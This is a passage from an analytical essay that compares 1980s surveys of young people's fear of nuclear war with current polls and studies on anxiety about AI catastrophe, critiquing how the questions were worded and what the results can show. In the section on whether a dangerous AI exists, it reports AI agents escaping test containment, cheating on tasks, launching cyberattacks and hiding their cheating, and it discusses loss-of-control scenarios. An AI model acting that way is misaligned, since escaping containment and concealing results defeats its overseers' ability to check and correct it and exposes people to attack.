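A 1984 Toronto survey illustrates this most clearly, because the same students answered several kinds of question. More than a thousand students at six public schools completed a 103-item questionnaire on many subjects. They first named their three greatest worries, unprompted. Later they rated nine worries from a list that included nuclear war, and said how often they felt afraid of nuclear war.

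In a survey of Toronto students, 51% named war or peace among their three greatest worries before anyone had mentioned the subject. When nuclear war appeared on a list of worries, 63% rated it very important. But only 24% felt fear or anxiety about it at least once or twice a week, and 8% felt it almost every day. Any of these figures could be used to say how many students worried about nuclear war, though the largest is about eight times the smallest.

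The gap between the unprompted and prompted results is probably larger than it looks, because the 510 include students who wrote about war in general. But the drop from 630 to 80 matters more to a parent or therapist, because most of the students who called nuclear war very important did not feel afraid of it from day to day.

Unprompted questions can produce high figures as well as low ones. In Finland, Solantaus and colleagues surveyed 6,851 people aged 12 to 18 by post as part of a study of health habits. Of the 81 per cent who answered, the same share, 81 per cent, named war as one of their three main fears, far more than named anything else. In Chicago, Offer and colleagues asked 356 high school juniors in 1983 and 1984 about problems facing the world, and only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy.

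These surveys don't show that Finnish teenagers were four times as frightened as American ones. The Finns could give three answers, which made any one subject more likely to appear, and they could mean any war. They were also writing about their own fears, while the Americans were discussing the state of the world. Finland's long border with the Soviet Union may have mattered too, but the surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much.

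Ranked questions allow a fairer comparison with other worries. In May 1983 John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor gave 913 students aged 11 to 19 in San Jose and Los Angeles a list of 20 worries, with nuclear war placed among them so that it would not stand out. Most of the students came from middle- and lower-income families. By average rating, nuclear war came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades, and 58 per cent were worried or very worried about it. When students picked their five greatest worries, nuclear war came second, after a parent's death. Bad grades presumably had a higher average rating because nearly everyone worried about them a little, while some students worried a great deal about nuclear war. About a third said they often thought about nuclear war, close to the share of senior boys in Monitoring the Future who often worried about it.

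Holmborg and Bergstrom gave an adapted version of Goldenring and Doctor's questionnaire to 917 Swedish pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils named nuclear war as their greatest worry more often than anything else (42 per cent), ahead of losing a parent.

Only 26 per cent of the same Swedish pupils thought that a nuclear war would definitely or probably happen in their lifetime, so at least some who named it as their greatest worry did not expect it. In California, more than half expected a war between the United States and the Soviet Union in their lifetimes, yet they ranked it below a parent's death. In the study comparing Soviet and American children, almost 90 per cent of the Soviet children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, though they were more optimistic than the Americans that it would not happen. These Soviet children were not typical, since they came from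 two summer camps, one of them for outstanding pupils, and nearly all had taken part in official peace education. Still, the three studies together suggest that the number of people who expect a disaster is not a reliable guide to the number who are worried about it.

Questions about expectation have their own wording problems. In 1984, Gallup asked a representative sample of 514 American teenagers how likely a nuclear war was to start in their lifetimes. Fifteen per cent said very likely and 51 per cent said somewhat likely, so one could report either that two-thirds thought nuclear war likely or that fewer than one in six thought it very likely. A quarter also said the possibility seriously influenced their plans for the future, which is closer to what parents want to know.

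### Adelson and Finn's charge

In 1985 Joseph Adelson and Chester E. Finn Jr. charged that activist researchers had used poor samples and leading questions to show that children were terrified of nuclear war. According to *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a Commentary essay attacking classroom lessons on nuclear war, they argued that amateurs had produced most of the surveys and that even the professionals had combined shoddy methods with an open political purpose. The essay adds that fear passes easily from adults to children, so a lesson meant to relieve children's fear might have caused it.

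Much of the criticism of the methods was fair. Educators for Social Responsibility, for example, gave out questionnaires whose results could show a need for the lessons it wanted taught. Mack and Beardslee had warned of possible "researcher bias", and Mack told The Harvard Crimson that people should be cautious about claiming that the findings so far were important.

Mack was less cautious elsewhere. In 1983 the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, published a teaching guide called *Choices*. Mack wrote in its opening pages that recent studies demonstrated "a significantly adverse impact on the emotional lives of young people" from the arms race. The studies had not shown this, and three years later his own collaborator, Beardslee, concluded that no study had shown serious psychological harm from the nuclear threat and that no large study had tested for it.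 Adelson and Finn were right to object to such claims.

Beardslee's 1986 review comes closest to a reply from the researchers, though he was answering critics in general. He granted that the early samples were unsystematic, but argued that better surveys had since found serious concern in every country they covered. He also thought the exact figure hardly mattered, because 30, 40 or 60 per cent would each be a very large number of young people. The second argument is much weaker than the first. The difference between 30 and 60 per cent often comes from how the question was worded, and someone deciding whether every school needs a lesson on nuclear war should know whether the figure counts young people who felt dread every day or those who ticked nuclear war on a list of worries.

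Some researchers had avoided leading questions before Adelson and Finn raised that objection. Goldenring and Doctor included nuclear war in a list with 19 other worries, and the Finnish and Toronto researchers let young people name their own. These studies still found a lot of worry. However, Goldenring and Doctor's sample came from only a few school systems, and better questions did not make the sample representative.

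Neither objection applies to Monitoring the Future. The survey used a random sample and listed nuclear war as one problem among many. Survey specialists ran it, and Bachman presented the nuclear results as part of work on young people's attitudes to the military and the draft. It still found a large rise in worry, so activist psychiatrists did not invent the fear, though they may have exaggerated it.

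People who accepted the same figures disagreed about what caused the rise. Groups in the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, cited such evidence against President Reagan's policies. In 1984 a columnist in Crisis Magazine cited Bachman's results but blamed the freeze movement. The columnist argued that Reagan's policies had differed little from President Carter's, and that what had changed was the movement's use of fear to recruit supporters, along with new attention from film and television producers.

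Part of this theory doesn't fit the dates well. According to Commentary, leaders of the freeze movement brought the subject into schools in the autumn of 1982, but the class of 1982 had answered Monitoring the Future that spring, so the lessons can't have caused the rise up to then. Beardslee also describes a steady rise from 1976, several years before Reagan took office. The wider anti-nuclear movement may still have contributed, and so may Reagan officials' talk of winning a nuclear war, which even the columnist called irresponsible. Answers to one survey question a year aren't enough to separate these causes.

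### The charge in 2026

Similar accusations followed the warnings by Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. The journalist Tenbarge (2026) argues in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that the AI industry uses apocalyptic claims to create market hype and influence regulation, and that these claims terrorise the public. President Trump instead blamed "very negative forces" for raising concerns about things that would not happen, and soon called fears of extinction a hoax, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

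Companies have a motive to make their products sound powerful, but that theory fits Coxon badly, since he gave up shares. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet also seems unlikely to help sell its products. Tenbarge says the claims are based on "literally nothing", which overlooks the break-outs from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer. A company could profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show how dangerous AI is. Public First polled 2,064 American adults in mid-September, and about half said that the AI leaders who issued warnings genuinely believed them.

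The argument also differs from the one in 1985 because there is so little evidence on children to dispute, whereas Adelson and Finn could attack questionnaires. To show that the public is frightened, Tenbarge describes the anxious messages she received after sharing a sceptical thread on Instagram. The messages show that some people were upset, but they came only from followers who chose to write to her. They also can't show whether the industry's warnings had made anyone more afraid.

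SmarterArticles says that the September news "did move the numbers", but the polls it cites from before and after the warnings used different questions, so they don't show which way opinion moved. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. In September 2026 Public First found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday do so. That total is made up of 17 per cent who thought it almost certain, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Someone who thinks a disaster unlikely may still call the risk moderate. Belief seems to have risen by ten points if the moderate group is counted, but fallen by 16 if it is left out.

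### What polls on AI have measured

The YouGov and Public First figures measure belief. Most American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, but this does not mean that most are distressed about it. Californian students expected a nuclear war, yet it was not their greatest worry. SmarterArticles emphasises the gap between belief and behaviour, noting that only about 300 people joined a London protest in February 2026 that the campaign group PauseAI called the largest ever held specifically about AI safety. But few people march about anything, and some may stay at home because they feel helpless.

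The same essay notes that AI was missing from Gallup's list of 16 national worries in March 2026, and takes this as a sign that Americans don't volunteer it as a concern. The list can't show this, because respondents could only choose from the items Gallup gave them. To find out whether people think of AI unprompted, a pollster would have to ask an open-ended question, as Solantaus did in Finland.

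The newest large survey of young people is Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), conducted with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures. It covered 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 in late February and early March. About 44 per cent of them (Education Week, 2026), or roughly 690, were students aged 14 to 18. Of the whole sample, 42 per cent agreed that AI made them anxious and 31 per cent that it made them angry. Anxiety had not changed much in a year, while anger had risen by nine points and excitement had fallen by 14 points to 22 per cent.

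Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest what some of this anxiety is about. Eight in ten thought AI tools designed for speed would probably make learning harder in future, and 42 per cent expected AI to harm their critical thinking. Among those with jobs, 48 per cent thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. None of the published results concerns extinction or loss of human control. The closest is that 83 per cent of school students who had talked to their parents about AI had discussed how it might affect the world in the future. Those conversations could have been about human extinction or about choosing a career.

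The 42 per cent therefore doesn't measure distress about AI doom. The survey also took place six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how young people reacted to his warning or Hubinger's.

Anxiety was much more common among people who never used AI (60 per cent) than among those who used it every day (28 per cent). People who dislike or fear a technology tend to avoid it, which would produce the same pattern even if using AI calmed nobody, so the difference doesn't show that using AI more would help a worried teenager.

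The Pew Research Center has asked adults for several years whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI. By mid-2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among those under 30 the figure was 55 per cent, the first majority in that age group. Because Pew repeated its question, its results are better evidence of a change than the comparison between YouGov and Public First. But the question does not separate concern about extinction from concern about jobs, cheating or fake videos, and the surveys leave out everyone under 18.

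No survey appears to have measured distress about AI catastrophe in a representative sample of minors, though pollsters can reach enough teenagers to do so. Gallup surveyed more of them in 2026 than in 1984, when it asked whether they expected a nuclear war and whether the possibility affected their plans. Two similar questions about AI catastrophe would separate young people's belief that it will happen from the effect of that belief on their lives. A third question, about jobs, would help distinguish fear of catastrophe from worry about work.

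Cold War polling suggests that figures for adults can be a poor substitute where young people have not been surveyed. In a Washington Post survey of February 1984, cited in Crisis Magazine, 64 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 named the nuclear build-up as their top concern, compared with 43 per cent of adults. Teenagers were also twice as likely as adults to say they had dreamed about nuclear war (24 per cent compared with 12 per cent).

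## Whether the fear goes with poor mental health

### Concern and despair

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman used Monitoring the Future data from 1975 to 1984 to compare seniors' worry about nuclear war with their hopelessness about it. Powell (2023) quotes their definitions in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. Nuclear concern depended mainly on how often a senior worried about the risk of nuclear war. Seniors who scored high on nuclear despair thought that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and doubted that the human race would come through as it had before.

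*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* describes the correlation between concern and despair as surprisingly low. How often a senior worried about nuclear war was almost unrelated to how hopeless that senior felt. Some worried often but still expected people to survive, while others expected annihilation but seldom thought about it.

Seniors with high concern were more interested in government, cared more about other social problems and were more inclined to take part in politics. They also had a stronger sense of political efficacy, the belief that people like themselves can influence what governments do. They tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they were not simply young supporters of the peace movement. Despair, by contrast, went with low self-esteem, acting out and other signs of poor mental health. Despairing seniors were more likely to feel worthless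 and cut off from their communities, and they distrusted political institutions and kept away from mainstream politics.

Diamond and Bachman concluded that "nuclear anxiety", as a single idea covering both, was too muddled to support claims about mental health. Their conclusion weakens both sides of the 1980s dispute. Some psychiatrists said the arms race was damaging children, but a rise in frequent worry did not show this. Critics who dismissed the worry figures had not shown that nobody was in trouble either, because researchers could find the troubled seniors mostly by asking about something other than worry.

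The despair measure has its own weakness, because the statement about the human race coming through tough times doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A depressed 17-year-old may take a dark view of any statement about the future, so some of the link between despair and low self-esteem could be general gloom affecting both measures. Rudoy and colleagues found something similar in the Midwest, where the adolescents who felt most threatened by nuclear war were also more pessimistic about their own futures. Powell's definition of despair also includes political apathy, which is a further problem because the two then go together by definition, whatever the data show.

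In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman concluded that people who wanted nuclear policy to change could sway the public more with arguments about how soon war might come than with arguments about how terrible it would be. They may have been right, but expecting annihilation was half of their measure of despair, so a campaign that followed this advice might have increased despair.

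### The Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire and later surveys

In 1986 the psychologist Michael Newcomb published the Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire, which has 15 items on four scales: nuclear concern, nuclear denial, nuclear support and fear of the future. He reported associations with depression, drug use and quality of life, and later tested whether other influences could explain them. The questionnaire covers both feelings and opinions. Someone can oppose nuclear weapons calmly, so adding the four scales together would make some people look more anxious than they were.

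Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, gave the questionnaire to 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The answers grouped in much the same way in all three countries, which suggests that the four scales don't apply only to American students. Women reported more concern and more fear for the future than men, and less denial and less support for nuclear weapons. Women also tend to report more anxiety and depression. If researchers don't account for sex, nuclear fear and depression can look connected just because women report more of both.

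After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Riad, Drobov and colleagues (2023) surveyed 591 university students in the Czech Republic that March and April, using items adapted from Cold War instruments (*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*). Students who often felt depressed at the possibility of nuclear war averaged 9.8 on a standard anxiety questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21, compared with 6.1 among those who did not. Answers to that nuclear item had a correlation of 0.38 with the anxiety score and 0.27 with a standard depression score, partly because the item itself asks about feeling depressed. But students who merely thought that the chances of nuclear war in their lifetime were very high also scored higher on both questionnaires, as Diamond and Bachman's findings on despair would suggest.

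Another Czech result fits their findings less well. The students' ratings of their concern about the war correlated more strongly with anxiety (0.45) than their answers to the nuclear item did. Concern seemed fairly healthy among American seniors filling in a form about national problems and less so among students a few weeks into a war in a nearby country, but the two groups were answering quite different questions. The Czech students also found the survey through social media and student unions, and about two-thirds were women, so the sample can't show how common these feelings were.

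The best recent sample, from Hajek, Kretzler and König's *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (2022), is of 3,091 adults aged 18 to 74, matched to the population by age, sex and region. Fear of nuclear war was associated with both probable depression and probable anxiety, even after adjusting for health, income-related circumstances such as employment, and habits such as smoking. But fear of nuclear war was hard to separate from fear of war in general, because the two correlated at 0.78. An older study by Boehnke and Schwartz, which Hajek and colleagues cite, found that university students who feared war were more anxious by temperament but scored no worse on a measure of mental health.

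### The Finnish follow-up

These researchers all asked about fear and mental health at the same time. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004), in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, asked Finnish teenagers about the fear first and checked their mental health about five years later. Poikolainen's team knew of no earlier follow-up study.

The teenagers were pupils at ten high schools in Helsinki and Jyväskylä, with an average age of almost 17. They filled in the first questionnaire in class between 4 December 1990 and 16 January 1991, the day before the Gulf War began. One question asked how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. In 1995 they answered the General Health Questionnaire, which covers strain, low mood, sleep lost to worry, and trouble coping. The researchers counted anyone who scored 5 or more as having a common mental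 disorder. Nearly a third of the sample scored that high, so the count includes many people a psychiatrist might not diagnose.

Odds ratios are easy to misread, so here is a made-up example. If 10 per cent of unworried teenagers develop a disorder, their odds are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 means that worried teenagers have twice those odds, 2 to 9, so 2 in every 11 of them, or about 18 per cent, develop a disorder.

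The Finnish figures work the same way.

| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Scored below 5 | Share scoring 5 or more | Odds ratio before adjustment | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 63 | 199 | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 72 | 151 | 32% | 1.51 | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 59 | 82 | 42% | 2.27 | 2.01 |

Among those who had been afraid every week, 59 had a high score and 82 did not, compared with 63 and 199 among those who had never been afraid. This gives an odds ratio of 2.27. The paper calls this kind of result a twofold risk, which overstates it, because the share with a high score was about 1.7 times as large among those afraid every week (42 per cent, against 24 per cent).

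The researchers first allowed for sex, age, social class, self-esteem, recent life events, physical symptoms, general anxiousness, depressive tendencies and having someone to confide in. They kept only the factors that still made a difference, which were general anxiousness and an "immature defence style". This style is a habit of coping with distress through such things as denial, blaming others or acting out. With both factors in the model, the odds ratio for weekly fear was 2.01, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.26 to 3.21. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 2.05.) The interval for less frequent fear ran from 0.88 to 2.05, so occasional fear may have made no difference. General anxiousness was a much better predictor than fear of nuclear war. The most anxious teenagers had about four and a half times the odds of later trouble that the least anxious had.

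Most of the losses came before the 1995 follow-up, which had a 92 per cent response rate. Of the 1,493 teenagers who answered the first questionnaire, only 709 agreed to be followed up, and after exclusions the analysis covered 626. The teenagers who stayed anonymous were similar to the volunteers at the start, except that they reported slightly fewer physical symptoms. The volunteers therefore seem fairly typical of the original group, but nobody can know how the anonymous teenagers were doing by 1995.

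A more serious problem is that the teenagers did not take the General Health Questionnaire in 1990. The researchers left out 23 people who had already used mental health services, but many unhappy teenagers never use them. The analysis also did not include other specific fears, such as losing a parent or failing at school. Teenagers who feared nuclear war every week may have feared many other things just as often, and the measure of general anxiousness would capture only some of that.

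This result seems to conflict with Diamond and Bachman's, because they used how often someone worried to measure the healthier reaction. Differences in the questions' wording probably explain much of the conflict. American seniors said how often they worried about a national problem, while the Finns said how often they had been afraid in the past month. In the earlier Toronto survey, most students who called nuclear war a very important worry did not feel afraid of it from week to week. Pupils who felt afraid weekly may also have been more hopeless, but the Finnish researchers did not ask whether pupils expected humanity to survive.

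### Cause and effect

Hajek and his co-authors suggest several ways fear of war could cause distress, including powerlessness, worry about relatives and a bleaker view of the future. But distress may instead cause the fear, or trouble at home may cause both.

Surveys done at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The German researchers acknowledge this, and accept that depression and anxiety may have led people to fear war. They found that for each step up their five-point scale of nuclear fear, the odds of probable anxiety rose by a factor of 1.54. If every step counted equally, someone who was extremely worried would have about 5.6 times the odds of someone who was not worried at all (1.54⁴). When the researchers also allowed for anxiety about the coronavirus, the factor for each step fell only to 1.47, so a tendency to worry about whatever is in the headlines explained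 only a little of the link. For depression, the factor fell from 1.22 to 1.14, so less of that link remained.

In the Czech survey, students who followed the war news every couple of hours averaged 11.0 on the anxiety questionnaire, compared with 6.5 among those who didn't follow it. Constant news may have made students both anxious and afraid of nuclear war, or anxious students may have been unable to stop checking it.

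The Finnish study is more informative because distress in 1995 cannot have caused fear in 1990. But distress already present in 1990 could have caused the fear and then continued or come back. Adjusting for general anxiousness and defence style lowered the odds ratio from 2.27 to 2.01. Poikolainen and colleagues take this small change as a sign that no important third factor remained, which only follows if the factors they didn't measure resemble the ones they did. For example, they didn't ask about the parents' mental health, which could easily affect both a child's fear and how the child is doing five years later.

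The title of their paper says that fear increases the risk. Their conclusion, which is more careful and better supported, is that fear may help to cause disorders or may only identify teenagers who were already vulnerable. Beardslee found no study showing serious harm when he reviewed the evidence in 1986, and the Finnish study has come closest since. Its result is a good reason to ask teenagers who feel this fear every week how they are doing more generally, but it doesn't show that removing the fear would prevent the illness.

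Researchers could test that by randomly assigning frightened teenagers to a treatment for the fear and seeing whether their depression also improved. They could also measure fear and depression in the same people several times to see which tended to rise first. None of the studies described above did either.

### What studies of AI anxiety measure

Studies of AI anxiety and mental health are multiplying, and most find a link. They are nearly all about something other than catastrophe.

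The usual measure of anxiety about AI is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, gave it to 3,270 German adults and found correlations of 0.32 with depressive symptoms and 0.34 with anxiety symptoms. These are close to the Czech figures for nuclear war, but the items are very different. Eight of the 21 are about learning to use AI or keeping up with it. The two closest to loss of control are about AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, and about robots becoming independent. Someone who strongly agreed with those two and strongly disagreed with everything else would score 33 out of a possible 147. The German average was almost 70, so a person terrified of runaway AI, but of nothing else about AI, would score far below average.

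Jin, Wu and Jin (2026), in *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students*, gave the same scale and a depression questionnaire to 1,610 students in November 2025. Tiredness, a symptom of depression, and fear of falling behind in AI were the main links between depression and AI anxiety. A statistical method for estimating the direction of influence suggested that it might run from tiredness to this fear. That would fit the idea that depression comes first, but the method gave that direction in only 55 per cent of repeated runs, barely better than chance, and all the answers came from one sitting. A tired student who worries about falling behind also has a problem with university or the job market that would exist even if everyone agreed AI was safe.

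Even studies that use the same scale don't always describe it the same way. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes the fourth subscale as concern about AI systems failing. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, the sample item for that subscale is about finding humanoid AI scary. The two studies' scores on this subscale may therefore not reflect the same fear.

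Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, reported that 96 per cent of 300 people surveyed in Saudi Arabia feared death in connection with AI. They had added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each statement in a general questionnaire about death, guilt and meaninglessness. But 143 of the 300 said they were not aware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. At least 86 agreed both that they often thought about death and felt anxious, and that they were not anxious about death because they were prepared for it. Many respondents must have ignored the added phrase or answered in a hurry. The survey also excluded anyone with a history of mental illness, so it couldn't have shown whether the fear goes with mental illness.

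In June 2023, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 American adults whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Their paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, treats such views as attitudes and does not test for a disorder. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements, and that lonelier and more neurotic people took a less favourable view of AI's effects. Neuroticism is a fairly stable tendency to feel bad, so it more likely shaped people's views of AI than the other way round. Opinions may have changed since, because the survey took place more than three years before the warnings of September 2026.

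Researchers have begun to treat the fear of catastrophe as a separate category of AI anxiety. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety* (Li and Huang, 2020) lists existential risk among eight factors behind AI anxiety. *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)*, tested on two samples of about 300 British adults, has a separate subscale for existential concerns, but this also includes concerns about whether AI might be conscious. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, lists existential and catastrophic anxiety as one of five kinds. Jo finds little evidence that AI anxiety causes psychiatric symptoms. The figures Jo cites for a link with symptoms come from 217 Romanian adults who answered questions about stress from technology in general.

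No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether young people who fear AI catastrophe have worse mental health than those who don't. There are individual cases, such as a younger user's post summarised in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026). After reading experts on alignment and extinction, the user described panic about the future, fear for family members and a loss of meaning, and found it all exhausting. This is clearly distress about AI doom, and it sounds much more like despair than concern. But the post doesn't show whether the user was well before reading the experts, and people who are worried but coping have less reason to write one like it.

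### How researchers could separate concern from despair about AI

Diamond and Bachman's distinction could probably be applied to AI, although nobody has tried this yet and the details here are a suggestion. Researchers could easily measure concern by asking teenagers how often they worry about AI killing most people or permanently taking control from them, alongside questions about crime, war and the climate. Adding the Finnish question about how often someone had felt afraid in the past four weeks would help identify those whose worry had become distressing.

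The measure of despair would need more rethinking. Diamond and Bachman counted the belief that annihilation was likely as part of despair, which would work badly for AI. A teenager can repeat a p(doom) from a researcher online as a fact about the world without feeling despair, and some people with high estimates work on the problem. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) is a better model because it used two separate questions. The first, answered by 862 engineering students, was how important it is to consider p(doom) when using or developing AI. The second was what their own estimate was, and the 664 who gave one were sharply split. Neither question was about distress, but the survey shows that researchers can ask students what they expect separately from how much it matters.

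To measure despair about AI, researchers could then leave out the estimate and ask teenagers directly about hopelessness: whether they think anything can still be done, and whether they see any point in planning for adult life. Since a depressed teenager might agree with any bleak statement, researchers should ask the same questions about another threat, such as climate change. They should also ask teenagers who see no point in planning whether they expect to be dead or unemployable.

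A separate measure of symptoms would still be needed. Ćudina, Živković and colleagues point out in *Development and Validation of Anxiety Due to Nuclear War Threat Scale* that anxiety can show itself in thoughts, emotions, bodily symptoms and behaviour, and that earlier nuclear questionnaires covered only some of these.

Above all, researchers would have to question the same teenagers more than once. Suppose that, among teenagers who were equally depressed in the autumn, those who despaired about AI were more depressed by the spring. It would then be harder to argue that the despairing teenagers had been depressed all along. A study already under way when a warning like Jacob Coxon's reached the news would be especially valuable, because researchers would know how each teenager had felt before hearing it.

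## What experts agreed on and how soon they expected disaster

A teenager who expects a catastrophe may be depressed, or may have listened to experts. During the Cold War, experts agreed that the means to cause a nuclear disaster existed and agreed about much of the damage it would do, but they argued about how likely it was. Experts on AI disagree about whether anyone has the means to cause a disaster, as well as how bad it would be and how likely it is.

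### Nuclear war

Experts knew what nuclear weapons could do because the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with them in August 1945. Physicists learned from the ruins and from hundreds of later tests how far blast, heat and radiation reach from a bomb of a given size. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, estimated that a large Soviet attack would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans. The range was wide because the toll depended on the targets, the weather and how many people found shelter, not because the physics was in doubt.

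Experts disagreed about the effect on the climate. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations in Science suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun for months. Temperatures in the middle of continents might fall to between 15 and 25 degrees below zero Celsius, even in summer. But their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, which left out the warmth that winds carry inland from the oceans. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider then used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to an autumn than a winter. In 1986 they called the most apocalyptic conclusions very improbable. They still saw a danger, because even moderate cooling in the growing season could ruin harvests and starve people far from any explosion. Climate scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay up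 for years. Well-informed people could therefore differ over whether humanity would survive a nuclear war, but hardly anyone doubted that a full-scale one would kill hundreds of millions.

Even people at the centre of events disagreed about the odds. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as one in a hundred. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, although the two men had sat in the same meetings and read the same intelligence.

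### Whether a dangerous AI exists

More than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they can do harm. The experts judged that existing systems were not capable enough. AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

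That judgement used evidence from before December 2025, and part of it no longer holds. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. An agent that breaks out of a test is still far from one that nobody can stop. But a parent who cites the February report as proof that AI can't do what the speech describes is relying on outdated evidence.

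The experts also disagree about what more capable AI would do. Some doubt that AI will ever have the abilities needed to cause a disaster, or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others point out that training can instil the wrong goal without anyone noticing. The report describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A mistake of this kind would be serious in a system that could resist correction. Such mistakes are also harder to find now that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use.

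*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the experimental evidence and rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak. The rating reflects how immature the tests are and does not mean that the risk is low.

How bad a loss of control would be is just as uncertain. Some of the experts who take the possibility seriously think it could end in extinction, while others picture people surviving with little say in what happens.

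Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Someone who sees the international report, the UN panel and the Security Council speech in the same week might count them as three separate authorities. The two reports reflect more than Bengio's opinion, because many other scientists worked on them, but they are not independent of each other.

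### What AI researchers told surveys

More than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher could want a slowdown to protect jobs, or because even a 1 per cent chance of extinction seems far too high.

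In 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, one of the largest surveys to collect estimates of the risk. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and that the middle 90 per cent ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could correctly report that the typical researcher says 5 per cent or that researchers average 16 per cent, but neither figure shows how widely researchers disagree.

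Critics objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, and that critics think a preoccupation with extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had used four wordings, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. This is a good reply to the charge that one odd phrase produced the result, but it doesn't address the deeper objection that researchers may have no special ability to foresee such things, however the question is worded.

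O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) make that objection in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3.4 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, and another 4 per cent concerned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. Only 7.6 per cent of the people invited replied, and the figures may well be different today because AI has advanced enormously since then.

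The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction some day and still worry most about fake news that is already spreading. In 1983, many of the Californian students likewise expected a nuclear war but worried more about losing a parent.

Two other studies produced figures of around 10 per cent that a reader could mistake for the chance of extinction. Experts surveyed in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. They answered once for a future in which AI remains a capable assistant and once for a future in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a joint project with the University of Queensland,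 272 experts answered anonymously over three rounds.

| Source | Outcome | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
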